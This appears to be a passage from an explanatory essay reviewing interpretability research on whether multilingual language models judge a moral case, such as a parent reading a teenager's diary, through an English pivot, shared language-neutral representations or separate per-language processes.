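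The model may have stored each fact separately in each language, since it learned each one in all five. But when Xiang and colleagues examined a version taught only in English, unlearning had barely changed how closely the languages aligned in the early and middle layers, and a steering vector then restored over half of the lost performance in English. So unlearning may have only blocked the English answer and left the fact in place.

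An example from Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, makes this second reading more plausible. They trained a model to unlearn facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. For a question about an invented author's genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. It seems more likely that the training blocked access to the fact from the question in Latin letters but not from the one in Devanagari, though a model could in principle store the fact separately for each script.

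The third condition therefore needs a baseline, just as agreement does. If a change made in English doesn't survive a rewording in English, we learn little about Chinese from its failure to carry over. The result also depends on the unlearning method: across the three that Skow and colleagues tested, the share of other languages that lost at least 90% of the unlearned knowledge ranged from 18% to 71%. Direction matters as well, since in *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) unlearning in French sometimes affected English more than unlearning in English affected French.

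Earlier researchers edited facts in models, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *CounterMoral* (2026) provides similar edits that each attach a new moral judgment to an action, which would allow a closer test of moral verdicts. A researcher could use such an edit in English to make a model approve of reading the diary, check that it still approves when the question is reworded, and then ask in Chinese and Hindi.

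Weeber, Ceron and Padó ran a similar test on political opinions in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* They trained two small models on statements from English-language party manifestos to make them lean left or right. The models' opinions shifted nearly as much in German, French, Spanish and Italian as in English. That is hard to explain if a model stores its opinions separately for each language, so it counts against D for these languages. It doesn't distinguish between the other explanations. The test also involved a broad shift in outlook, which may spread more easily than a change to one verdict.

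### The argument from agreement, premise by premise

The informal argument that matching verdicts show one judgment has more steps than it first appears to:

1. The model gives the same verdict in both languages.
2. The two versions ask the same question.
3. Separate judgments would probably have produced different verdicts.
4. So a single process inside the model produced both.
5. A single process that produces verdicts is a single judgment.

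A one-word verdict makes the first premise easy to satisfy. The model might answer "wrong" in English because the parent invaded the girl's privacy, but in Hindi because the parent should have talked to her first. Asking how wrong it was, or what would have excused it, makes accidental agreement less likely.

The second premise fails if the translation changes something that matters morally, as 偷看 does. Identical verdicts could then mean that the model missed the difference.

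The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. Separate judgments will agree when a question is easy or when their training was similar, which may be why different models agreed on the questions where Labat and colleagues found agreement across languages. Suppose a single judgment would give matching verdicts 95% of the time, allowing for some randomness, and separate but similarly trained judgments would match 90% of the time. Each match then multiplies the odds in favour of a single judgment by only 1.06 (0.95/0.90), while each mismatch halves them (0.05/0.10). If separate judgments matched only half the time, a match would nearly double the odds. The rate of agreement between different models is a rough guide to which figure is realistic. If a model's English and Hindi verdicts match no more often than two unrelated models' English verdicts, the matches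 are not evidence of a single judgment.

Even if the model shares something across languages, step four is too strong, because the shared part may only be the description of the case, as in C. The last premise is doubtful for a different reason. A model might condemn any story that mentions someone's private belongings. This single process would give the same verdict in every language, and removing it would change the verdicts in all of them at once. But it would be a poor candidate for a judgment about this case, because it would ignore the danger to the daughter.

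### One judgment or a shared pipeline?

Under A and B, the model makes one judgment because its languages share a pipeline. People sometimes treat the single judgment and the shared pipeline as rival explanations, but under A and B the second explains the first.

That same fact means the verdicts in different languages are not independent evidence. Suppose three families bring the diary question to one judge through three interpreters and receive the same ruling. The third family learns from the other two that its interpreter probably did a decent job, but not whether the judge was right. Likewise, agreement under A or B is some evidence that the model converted the question accurately from each language, but not that the verdict is right, because a model that gives too little weight to a teenager's privacy will do so in every language.

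The distinction is real in C, where the languages share a pipeline but not a judgment. Agreement there gives some support to the weighing, but none to the description of the case being weighed. D comes closest to providing independent judgments, although a mistake in the shared training data would still affect them all. The strength of agreement as evidence under D therefore depends on how often the judgments are wrong in several languages at once.

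### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are for pure versions of the four explanations. They assume that any training or patching affects how the model makes the judgment, not just whether it gives an answer.

| Test | A: English pivot | B: language-neutral judgment | C: shared description, separate weighing | D: separate, with similar training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on English hidden states, tested on Chinese | Detects the verdict in middle layers, where the states resemble English | Detects the verdict in middle layers, where the states favour no language | Detects the facts of the case, but not reliably the verdict | Detects neither reliably |
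| Patching states from a Chinese run about an idly curious parent into the English run | Changes the English verdict if the donor state comes after the conversion to English | Changes the English verdict, and works equally well in the other direction | Changes the facts, which the model then weighs as it usually does in English | Has no consistent effect on the verdict |
| Training in English only to approve of reading the diary | Changes the verdict in every language | Changes the verdict in every language, as would training in Hindi only | Changes the English verdict, and others only if the shared description changes | Changes only the English verdict |
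| Shared errors | Errors of judgment recur in every language; conversion errors affect one language | Errors of judgment recur in every language, with no special link to English | Misread facts recur; errors of weighing need not | Only errors common to the training in each language recur |
| Changing the reasoning language but not the question | Changes little, because the judging stays English-like | Changes little, because the judging stays neutral | Can change the verdict by changing the weights | Can change both the reading of the facts and the verdict |

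## The evidence that models work through English internally

People believed in the English pivot (explanation A) before anyone had tested it. Models often do better on non-English questions when told to translate them into English first, which made it plausible that they do something similar unprompted. Wendler and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that described a chatbot as thinking in English and translating into Estonian at the last moment. As far as they knew, nobody had looked for this step in a model's hidden states, so they looked for it in Llama 2.

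### English words in the middle layers of Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens, which ranks tokens rather than languages. Many tokens belong to several languages ("an" is common in English, French and German), so the researchers wrote prompts with only one sensible next word and chose words that clearly belong to one language.

There were three tasks. A translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth, "fleur" ("flower"), and leaves the Chinese blank. A repetition prompt shows Chinese words written twice and leaves out the last copy. A fill-in prompt describes something in Chinese, such as a thing that grows in gardens and is given as a gift, with its name left blank. The right answer to all three is "花" ("flower").

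For the Chinese tests they used 139 words that are a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation. They could then compare two probabilities at every layer j, using the hidden state h^(j) at the end of the prompt:

P(Chinese) = P(next token = "花" | h^(j))

P(English) = P(next token = "flower" | h^(j))

The two probabilities don't add up to one because other tokens get the rest. In the translation and fill-in tasks, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply, then declined as that of "花" slowly increased. "花" overtook "flower" and rose sharply in the last five layers. All three sizes of Llama 2 followed this pattern, and German, French and Russian gave similar results. In the translation task, neither the original word nor the answer was in English.

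Wendler and colleagues also measured two other things. The first was the entropy of the lens's predictions, which is about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens are equally likely and close to zero if one token is nearly certain. The second, which they call token energy, measures how much of a hidden state bears on the choice of the next word at all. If u_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, then

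E(h)² = (average over t of cos²(h, u_t)) / (average over s, t of cos²(u_s, u_t))

A state with an energy of 20% is only a fifth as well aligned with the vocabulary as a typical token is. On the translation task, the largest model went through three phases:

| Layers of Llama 2 70B | Entropy | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
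| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Because token energy is so low in the middle phase, Wendler and colleagues don't conclude that Llama 2 works in English. Most of a middle-layer state points in directions that the logit lens can't decode. Those directions must hold some information the model needs later, including that the answer should be in Chinese.

They propose instead that the middle layers work in a "concept space". For example, the state that represents the idea of a flower lies near every token that could express it, in any language, and it lies nearest the English token because most of the training text was English. On this reading, Llama 2's common internal language is "not English but concepts", and the concepts are biased towards English. They reject the more literal view that the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then starts again from the English word.

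This puts their reading somewhere between explanation A and explanation B, in which the model judges in language-neutral representations. The difference matters for the diary question because a literal translation could lose the secrecy in 偷看 ("read secretly"), while a concept that lies closer to English words could still include it. Other papers sometimes cite the stronger version, as when *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* describes a hypothesis that models convert non-English input into English before producing an answer.

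The model's vocabulary may cause part of the detour through English. In the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English word, while in most other languages the English word's probability still rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour is weaker where a language has its own tokens. Many newer models have much larger vocabularies than Llama 2, so they may show less of a detour, though their training data also differs.

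The experiment is also limited to toy problems with one-word answers. Apart from an initial check on Mistral 7B, it tests only models from one family, which was trained overwhelmingly on English.

### Models trained on more Japanese or Chinese

If the middle layers favour English only because English dominated the training text, a model trained on a different mix of languages should favour another language. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this with three 13-billion-parameter models. Llama 2's training text contained hardly any Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training, mostly on Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

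Zhong and colleagues used the same three tasks with 166 sets of matching words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Many of these words take several tokens, so they fed the tokens in one at a time, read the probability of each at the same layer, and multiplied them (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ). On the fill-in task, the middle layers favoured these languages:

| Model | Training text | Japanese prompts | French prompts | Chinese prompts |
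|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2, then 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese | English and Japanese | Both, but more English | Both, but more English |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Japanese | More English than Japanese | More Japanese than English |

LLM-jp, the most informative of the three models, had no single pivot language. In its middle layers, English was more prominent when the answer was in French, and Japanese was more prominent when it was in Chinese. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the language of the answer. Swallow didn't always fit this rule. When it translated between French and Chinese, Japanese was more prominent for French answers than for Chinese ones, and Zhong and colleagues could not establish why.

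They also asked the models, in Japanese, in which month the new school term starts in Japan. All three correctly answered April, but in Llama 2's middle layers the lens ranked "nine" first, for September, when American schools usually start. "Four", for April, ranked first only in the later layers, as the model switched to Japanese. "Nine" ranked first in only one layer of Swallow and in no layer of LLM-jp.

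Of the examples in this work, the school-term one comes closest to a question on which communities differ. It suggests that English-heavy training can bring in American assumptions as well as English words. The model also overrode such an assumption before answering. But this is a single question, read through the logit lens, so we can't tell from it how often the override fails. A model asked in Japanese about the diary might similarly lean towards an American view of teenage privacy, and it might or might not correct itself before answering.

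The last step, from pivot language to answer, seems fairly simple, at least for single words. Zhong and colleagues took 30 pairs of English and Japanese words in Swallow and averaged the change in the hidden state between layers 26 and 40. Adding this average vector to states from layer 26 changed the top-ranked words from English to Japanese. The largest changes were in a few of the state's 5,120 dimensions. The same vector worked for words with different meanings, so it apparently changes the language and preserves most of the meaning.

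*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* compared Aya-23 8B, which its developers trained on a balanced mix of languages, with Llama 3.1 8B, trained mostly on English, and Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B, a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese. When the models translated from English into Chinese, English had the highest probability in Llama 3.1 until the final layers, while Chinese had the highest probability through most of Chinese-LLaMA-2. In Aya-23, several languages gained probability between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was not part of the task.

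English still had the highest probability in Aya-23. This example is weak evidence because the word to be translated was English, but English also stood out in the analysis of all 54 translation tasks. A more balanced training mix therefore seems to weaken the lean towards English without removing it.

The language of the answer significantly changed the probabilities of 12 of the 13 languages tested, compared with seven for the language of the question. So the lens, at least as these researchers used it, may reveal more about how a model prepares its answer than about how it processes the question.

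### Whole sentences and steering

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied open-ended writing rather than single words. They had four larger models continue prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, 720 sentences per model. They then decoded the middle layers with the logit lens and looked for an English equivalent of each word. They used GPT-4o to classify whether a decoded word was a translation or close synonym, and checked 100 of its classifications by hand.

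In one example, Llama 3.1 70B writes in French about a boat on a calm lake. "Water", "lake" and "sun" appear in the middle layers before the model writes "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English equivalent appears before grammatical words such as "du" and "le". This pattern broadly held for Llama and Aya-23 35B across the whole test, with nouns and verbs often appearing in English first and prepositions and articles rarely doing so. A model that composed an English sentence and then translated it should need English grammatical words too, so this is evidence against the most literal version of the pivot.

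For Mandarin, Schut and colleagues found English equivalents for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya-23. Gemma had the least multilingual training and Aya the most. Model size may also matter. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports that the middle layers of larger models tend to favour an answer in the question's own language over its English version.

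These percentages have no comparison group because Schut and colleagues searched only for English words. We don't know how often German equivalents, for example, would have turned up while a model wrote French. Some words, like "water", are spelled the same in English and Dutch, so when one turns up, we can't tell which language it is in.

The second experiment by Schut and colleagues is stronger evidence because they changed the hidden states instead of only reading them. For each of 72 words, such as "animal" and "money", they built a steering vector in each language by subtraction, using sentences in that language. They then gave a model a prompt in French, for example, and added one of these vectors to its hidden states, along with a second vector to keep the output in French. An attempt succeeded if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word.

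English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors made from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from all languages should work about equally well if models represented concepts the same way in every language. They conclude that the models select their content words in a space centred on English, and present this as a challenge to Wendler and colleagues, whom they read as arguing for a universal space.

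The result is causal, but it has another explanation. A steering vector is only an estimate. Suppose the vector made from language L is

v_L = c + e_L

where c is a direction for the concept that belongs to no language, and e_L is the error in estimating it. If the model handles English better than French, e_L may well be smallest for English. The English vector would then steer best even though the concept itself was neutral. With Llama 3.1's tokenizer, the target words averaged 1.4 tokens in English but 2.1 in German, which could make the German vectors less precise. Vectors for the same word in different languages were also quite similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Making the French and German vectors from many more sentences would help to settle this, because random errors would average out and a real advantage for English would not.

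The test was also narrow. The researchers reported results for the layers where steering worked best, and they counted steering as successful if it got one word into a sentence. They did not try to change a model's decisions.

In a third experiment, they blended the hidden states for a question about a country's capital in two languages. For Canada, the Dutch and English versions give

α·h(hoofdstad van Canada) + (1 − α)·h(capital of Canada)

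As α changed, the language of the answer changed, but the models mostly stayed about as accurate as they were in the two languages separately. This suggests that the two versions share a representation of the fact. The models also answered in English more readily than in other languages. Schut and colleagues take this as further evidence for an English-centred space, but it could equally be a bias in choosing the output language.

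They offer two ways to reconcile their findings with those of Wendler and colleagues. A model might encode a concept in several ways but use only some of them when it writes. Or the tasks might differ too much to compare, since a prompt with one correct next word constrains the model far more than an open-ended sentence does.

*Separating Syntax from Language* used activation patching on translations and found that English behaved differently from other languages in Aya Expanse and Llama. Patching from or into translations with English as the target language changed the output less than expected. The paper tentatively suggests that English represents meaning more neutrally in these models' inner layers. If so, "English-like" and "language-neutral" would partly describe the same thing, and explanations A and B would be hard to tell apart.

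### Do the methods measure the same thing?

Most of this evidence depends on the logit lens, and the main objection is that other methods produce different results. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages.

The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which corrects for the fact that a middle-layer state may not yet be in the format that the unembedding matrix expects. For each layer j, researchers train a matrix A_j and a vector b_j to convert that layer's states into an approximation of the final state, and only then read off the words:

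softmax(W_U (A_j h + b_j))

The third method ignores words and looks at where a state lies. Bayazit and colleagues collected hidden states from text in each language and fitted a bell-shaped cloud of points (a Gaussian distribution) to each language at each layer. They could then compute which language's cloud a new state most probably belongs to:

P(language ℓ | h) = p(h | ℓ) / Σ_m p(h | m)

They first repeated the single-word tests. English competed strongly with the correct language in Llama 2 7B, less in Aya-23 8B, and least in Apertus 8B, the most multilingual of the three. This fits the earlier findings about training data.

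The methods' results diverged when Bayazit and colleagues tested them on natural text, including 882 exam-style questions in ten languages other than English. For the lenses, they had the models generate short continuations from middle-layer states and used a classifier to identify the language. The logit lens gave English by far the most probability, while the tuned lens and the geometric method both favoured the language of the question. The logit lens and the geometric method differed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1.

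In OLMo 2, a model trained mainly on English, the geometric method found that states from different languages stayed clearly separate through almost the whole model. Yet the same states often decoded as a language other than that of the prompt. During training, the geometric separation was present from the first saved version tested, while the shift to other languages in decoded text slowly increased.

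How can a state decode as English without being near the English states? A toy example helps. Suppose only two numbers in the state matter. The first measures how strongly it represents "flower". The second reflects the language of the text, with English text clustering around −5 and Chinese text around +5. A Chinese prompt produces the state (2, 5), well inside the Chinese cluster. Now suppose that the unembedding matrix has the row (3, 0) for "flower" and (2, 0.1) for "花". The scores are

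z("flower") = 3 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 6

z("花") = 2 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5

If "flower" and "花" are the only two candidates, the logit lens gives "flower" a probability of 82%, while the geometric method classifies the same state as Chinese with near certainty. Both results are correct, because the state encodes language in a direction that barely affects the unembedding matrix's output. Later layers can still use that information to produce "花". The low token energy in Llama 2's middle layers suggests that real states can hold plenty of such information.

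None of the three methods can serve as the standard for judging the others. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because its training would hide what they were looking for. If a middle-layer state encodes "flower" and the model goes on to write "花", the tuned lens learns to read that state as "花". The tuned lens's low figures for English are therefore weak evidence against a pivot. Bayazit and colleagues raise the same concern about their own results.

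A different weakness of the geometric method is that it may discard information that identifies the language. Before fitting the clouds, it keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variation between states. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined this step in a similar measure. In some layers of several models, two directions accounted for 98% of the variation. A probe given only those two directions could do no better than chance at identifying the language, while one given only the discarded directions was right 96–99% of the time.

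The two studies used different models, so it isn't clear how much this affected Bayazit and colleagues' results. It could explain some of them, such as the layers in which the languages seem to mix, because a method that can't detect the language will give every language about the same probability. It doesn't easily explain why the method gave the question's own language a high probability in other layers.

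The geometric method still shows movement towards English in some models. Aya-23 showed a temporary but pronounced shift towards the English cloud, and in Llama 2 some states moved towards English and others towards different languages. In Apertus, states that left the cloud of the question's language almost always moved towards a language other than English. The study covers mostly models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and includes no interventions. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't tell which method, if any, best reflects the model's computation.

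### What this means for a moral verdict

English words are often the easiest to decode from the middle layers of English-heavy models, even when neither the question nor the answer is in English. Several groups have found this in different models, and the amount of English falls as training becomes more multilingual. It is much less certain that the models compute in English. The steering experiment supports that claim without relying on the logit lens, but it covers only four models and one kind of task. Its result could also arise because the English vectors are more precise.

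The timing of the English phase also makes these findings harder to apply to moral questions. In Llama 2, English became visible just as the entropy collapsed, when the model had already narrowed thousands of possible words down to a few. The processing that led to this happened in earlier layers, where the lens showed no language. The model may therefore settle on an answer first and use English only as part of putting it into words. The order may vary between models, since Qian and Scherrer found that the three models they studied defaulted to English one layer before the content appeared.

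None of these experiments involved a moral verdict. The models translated "flower", named capitals and wrote sentences about animals. If Llama 2 were given the diary question in Chinese, "wrong" might well outrank "错" in the middle layers. But that would be expected under both A and B, and even under C or D if the model judged the case in Chinese before it began to choose a word. A better test of A would look for information lost in conversion to English. Researchers could ask the question once with 偷看 and once with a plain verb for reading, then check whether the model's internal states still differ after the point where English words appear. If the difference vanished there, and the verdict no longer depended on whether the parent had read the diary secretly, that would be good evidence that the model had judged an English version of the case.

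## The evidence for representations that belong to no language

Finding "flower" in the middle layers of Llama 2 doesn't show whether the underlying internal state is specific to English. Another kind of test avoids English altogether. If a model stores a word's meaning in the same form for every language, inserting its internal state for a German word while it translates from French into Chinese should make it produce the Chinese word with the German word's meaning.

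### Moving a concept between languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran this test on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They began with a simpler patch. The donor prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the state at the end of the donor prompt to the end of the target prompt, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 such pairs of prompts:

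| Layer patched | Most probable answer | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | None |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | Changes the language only |
| 17–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | Changes the language and the concept |

The output language therefore seems to reach the end of the prompt first, and the concept a few layers later. In the layers between, the two are separate enough for a patch to change one without the other.

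*Separating Syntax from Language* reports a similar order for short phrases and sentences, with an extra step at the start. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, patches changed the word order first, then the language, then the concept. One of the three models, mGPT, was trained on a balanced mix of languages, and the logit lens showed no English in its inner layers. It followed the same order, so a model can separate language from concept without visibly passing through English. But the order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall by Fierro and colleagues, in which the concept came before the language.

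The first experiment fits two hypotheses. One is that the model represents concept and language independently, for instance as a sum

z = z_C + z_ℓ

where z_C stands for the concept and z_ℓ for the language. The other is that every concept is tied to its language, so the model needs a separate procedure for each pair, such as German to Italian or French to Chinese. With ten languages, the first hypothesis requires ten procedures for producing words, and the second requires ninety.

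To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept over several languages. They took the states for "book" from five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages and five different output languages. They then put the average in place of the French word for "lemon". If the first hypothesis is right, the average over k prompts is

(1/k) Σ_i (z_C + z_ℓi) = z_C + (1/k) Σ_i z_ℓi

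If the model represents concepts separately from language, averaging its representations of a concept across languages preserves the concept and mixes only the language information. If its concepts are language-specific, the average is a mixture of different concepts, which the model has no procedure for translating.

Llama 2 still produced the Chinese word for "book", and gave it a higher probability than when the state came from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so the variety of languages mattered. The model could also define the concept from an averaged state about as well as from the word itself, or better. Dumas and colleagues found the same gain from averaging in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya-23 8B.

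Part of this gain may come from removing ambiguity rather than from better translation. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on 398 nouns and had native speakers inspect the answers. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Without a patch, the model translated it into English as "avocado", while the averaged state produced "attorney", the expected answer. Other languages use different words for the two, so averaging over many languages keeps only one meaning and removes the ambiguity.

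Averaging across languages keeps what they have in common, so it is a poor way to study a meaning that only one of them expresses. Dumas and colleagues point out that they tested very simple concepts and no language-specific ones, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The secrecy in 偷看 ("read secretly") poses a similar problem. Averaging the Chinese, English and Hindi states for reading a diary might produce a usable concept of reading, but it would not show whether the model had kept the secrecy when it read the Chinese version.

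Körner and colleagues mainly wanted to know when shared concepts arise, so they applied the method to 26 versions of EuroLLM 1.7B saved at intervals during its training on 4 trillion tokens. For most pairs of languages, patching with averaged states worked about as well as ordinary translation, or better, from early in training. The model therefore does not seem to have learned each language separately and merged the concepts later. Even in early versions, wrong answers were more often near misses (such as "dress" for "skirt") than unrelated words, which suggests that the averaged states held part of the meaning before the model could express it precisely.

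Körner and colleagues also compared averaged states from languages other than English with states from a task in which the model copied an English word. When the answer had to be in Chinese or Russian, the English states did no better than the averaged ones, and sometimes worse. In Schut and colleagues' steering experiment, by contrast, English vectors generally worked best. Körner and colleagues' comparison is somewhat unfair to English, because the English state came from a single kind of prompt while the others were averaged over as many as 42 language pairs, which cancels random errors. The same problem favored English in Schut and colleagues' experiment, so neither study is strong evidence about whether the concepts themselves lie closer to English.

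### Features that several languages share

Patching a whole hidden state moves everything in it at once, while examining its features separately shows which parts the languages share. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler et al., 2025) found that models encode grammatical concepts in feature directions common to very different languages. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu et al., 2024) makes a broader claim, borrowing from neuroscience the idea that separate brain regions process sights, sounds and words and pass the results to a common hub for meaning. It found that a language model's middle layers give similar states to inputs with the same meaning in different languages, and that models which also process images or audio behave similarly. The logit lens could decode this common space into words in the model's main training language.

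Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, traced one such computation from start to finish. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller commercial model, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Anthropic describes the alternative to shared representations as a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running in parallel, which is close to explanation D, where each language has its own process.

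Their tool was a cross-layer transcoder. It works like a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the feed-forward networks add at each layer. A feature at layer j can contribute to the output of that layer and of every later one:

m̂_k = Σ_(j≤k) W_dec^(j→k) z_j + b_k

Here z_j lists how strongly each feature is active at layer j, and m̂_k is the reconstructed output of the feed-forward network at layer k. Researchers can use this to trace which features strengthen or weaken others as the model produces an answer.

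In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the text and turned largeness into the right word in that language. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced only the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced only the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". Both sets of replacement features came from an English prompt, yet they also worked in French and Chinese. Replacing the early language features changed only the language of the answer.

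The synonym experiment took an operation, not just a word, from an English prompt and applied it to French and Chinese inputs. This is about as close as any of this work comes to showing a shared process rather than a shared vocabulary of concepts. But Lindsey and colleagues made the synonym features six times as active as normal, and the effect appeared only from about four times. The sharing was also partial. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three computations.

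A wider test covered paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. If A and B are the sets of features active for the two versions, their overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Lindsey and colleagues compared the overlap in active features between translations of a paragraph with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, to see how much came from features that are active on almost any text. Translations shared more features in the middle layers than at the beginning or end. The overlap was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

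The multilingual features for largeness still had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which relied more on additional features for saying a particular thing in that language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is the default output. This would also explain the logit lens results, since the lens would mostly pick up the direct connections to English.

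If English were what holds the languages together, a model that had never learned it should share less. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models to find out. They gave small 12-layer networks text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the English share from 90% down to 20%. One more model learned from equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. They then measured how evenly each feature f was active across languages:

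H(f) = −Σ_l p_l(f) log p_l(f)

In this formula, p_l(f) is the share of the text sequences activating feature f that are in language l. They rescaled the result so that a feature active in only one language scores 0 and a feature equally active in every language scores 1.

In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The model trained without English followed the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Models with only four layers did not follow it, which may mean that a network needs a certain depth to form a shared middle stage. English did have some influence, since the overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training text grew.

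A feature can score high without representing any meaning, for example by responding to digits or full stops. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also traced the computation for particular sentences, such as a list of the seasons with the last word missing. The middle layers again used features that several languages share, although the computations for determiners (words such as "the") remained largely specific to each language. These results count against the strictest version of explanation A, in which a model can connect languages only through English or another dominant language. They come mostly from models with fewer than 200 million parameters, with a check on the larger Llama 3.2 1B.

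### Separating content from the signal to write in English

If English is only a default for the output, the signal for English should contain no information about the particular sentence. Qian and Scherrer tested this prediction with their donor controls.

They looked for sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another, for instance well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time, and compared four donors:

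- **Matched.** This state comes from the successful translation of the same sentence. It can supply content, a language signal or both, so an improvement alone doesn't reveal which one mattered.
- **Shuffled.** This state comes from the successful translation of a different sentence. It has the same language signal but the wrong content, so any effect it reproduces can't depend on the content of the original sentence.
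- **Mean.** This is the average over all the successful runs. A shuffled donor might do badly just because its wrong content gets in the way, and averaging removes most of that content. Averaging also shrinks the list of numbers, so Qian and Scherrer scaled it back to the usual size to make sure that a failure wouldn't simply be due to a weaker patch.
- **Mean difference.** This is the average successful state minus the average failing state. They added it to the failing state, which keeps the sentence's own content in place. If it works, the signal is close to a single direction that is the same for every sentence.

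At layer 16 of the model's 34, all four had nearly the same effect. Qian and Scherrer scored how much the output overlapped with a correct English translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Patches raised the score by 6 to 8 points at layer 15 and by 28 to 32 points at layer 16. The matched and shuffled donors differed by only 0.02 points at layer 16, so the donors there supplied a signal to write English but no detectable information about the sentence.

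Content arrived one layer later. To measure it, Qian and Scherrer used pairs in which both translations were into the same language, so a patch could improve the content but not switch the language. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the score by 1.79 points. The shuffled donor, a state from the wrong sentence, lowered it by 2.35, as one would expect if that state contained the wrong content. The mean donor lowered it by only 0.34 but still fell short of the matched donor, so interference can't account for the whole difference.

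The effect was much larger in reading comprehension, where the model read a passage and chose one of four answers. Qian and Scherrer selected questions that it answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and patched from the first language into the second. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed at 0.26 and 0.24, about chance. The share of questions on which the patched model and the donor run gave the same answer rose from 0.30 to 0.80.

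These controls rule out the possibility that the donor merely put the model into a better state for answering questions, but they don't establish what form the transferred content takes. The model answers with a letter from A to D, and the letters are the same in every language, so by layer 17 the donor may contain little more than "B". The translation test has a similar limit, since both runs were about to write in the same language. If a researcher offered "wrong" and "not wrong" as options A and B for the diary question, a successful patch from Chinese into English could likewise transfer just a finished choice. It wouldn't show that the two languages share the weighing of privacy against protection that led to that choice.

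When the successful translation was into a language other than English, patches usually began to change the output language only around layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in two other models:

| Model | Number of layers | English default | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

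In Llama, the change to English was gradual and the matched donor already had a slight advantage at layer 13, so the first two stages are harder to tell apart.

The late choice of language seems to conflict with Dumas and colleagues, who found that the output language came before the concept. But the donor prompts in their experiment were for translation into Italian, which would belong to the group of languages that switch early. Qian and Scherrer describe that group as English or well-resourced languages in Latin script. The late group includes closely related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, and even a matched patch changed the language of only about one answer in ten in that group. Qian and Scherrer caution that they patched only the last position in the prompt, so the choice between such languages may depend on information elsewhere.

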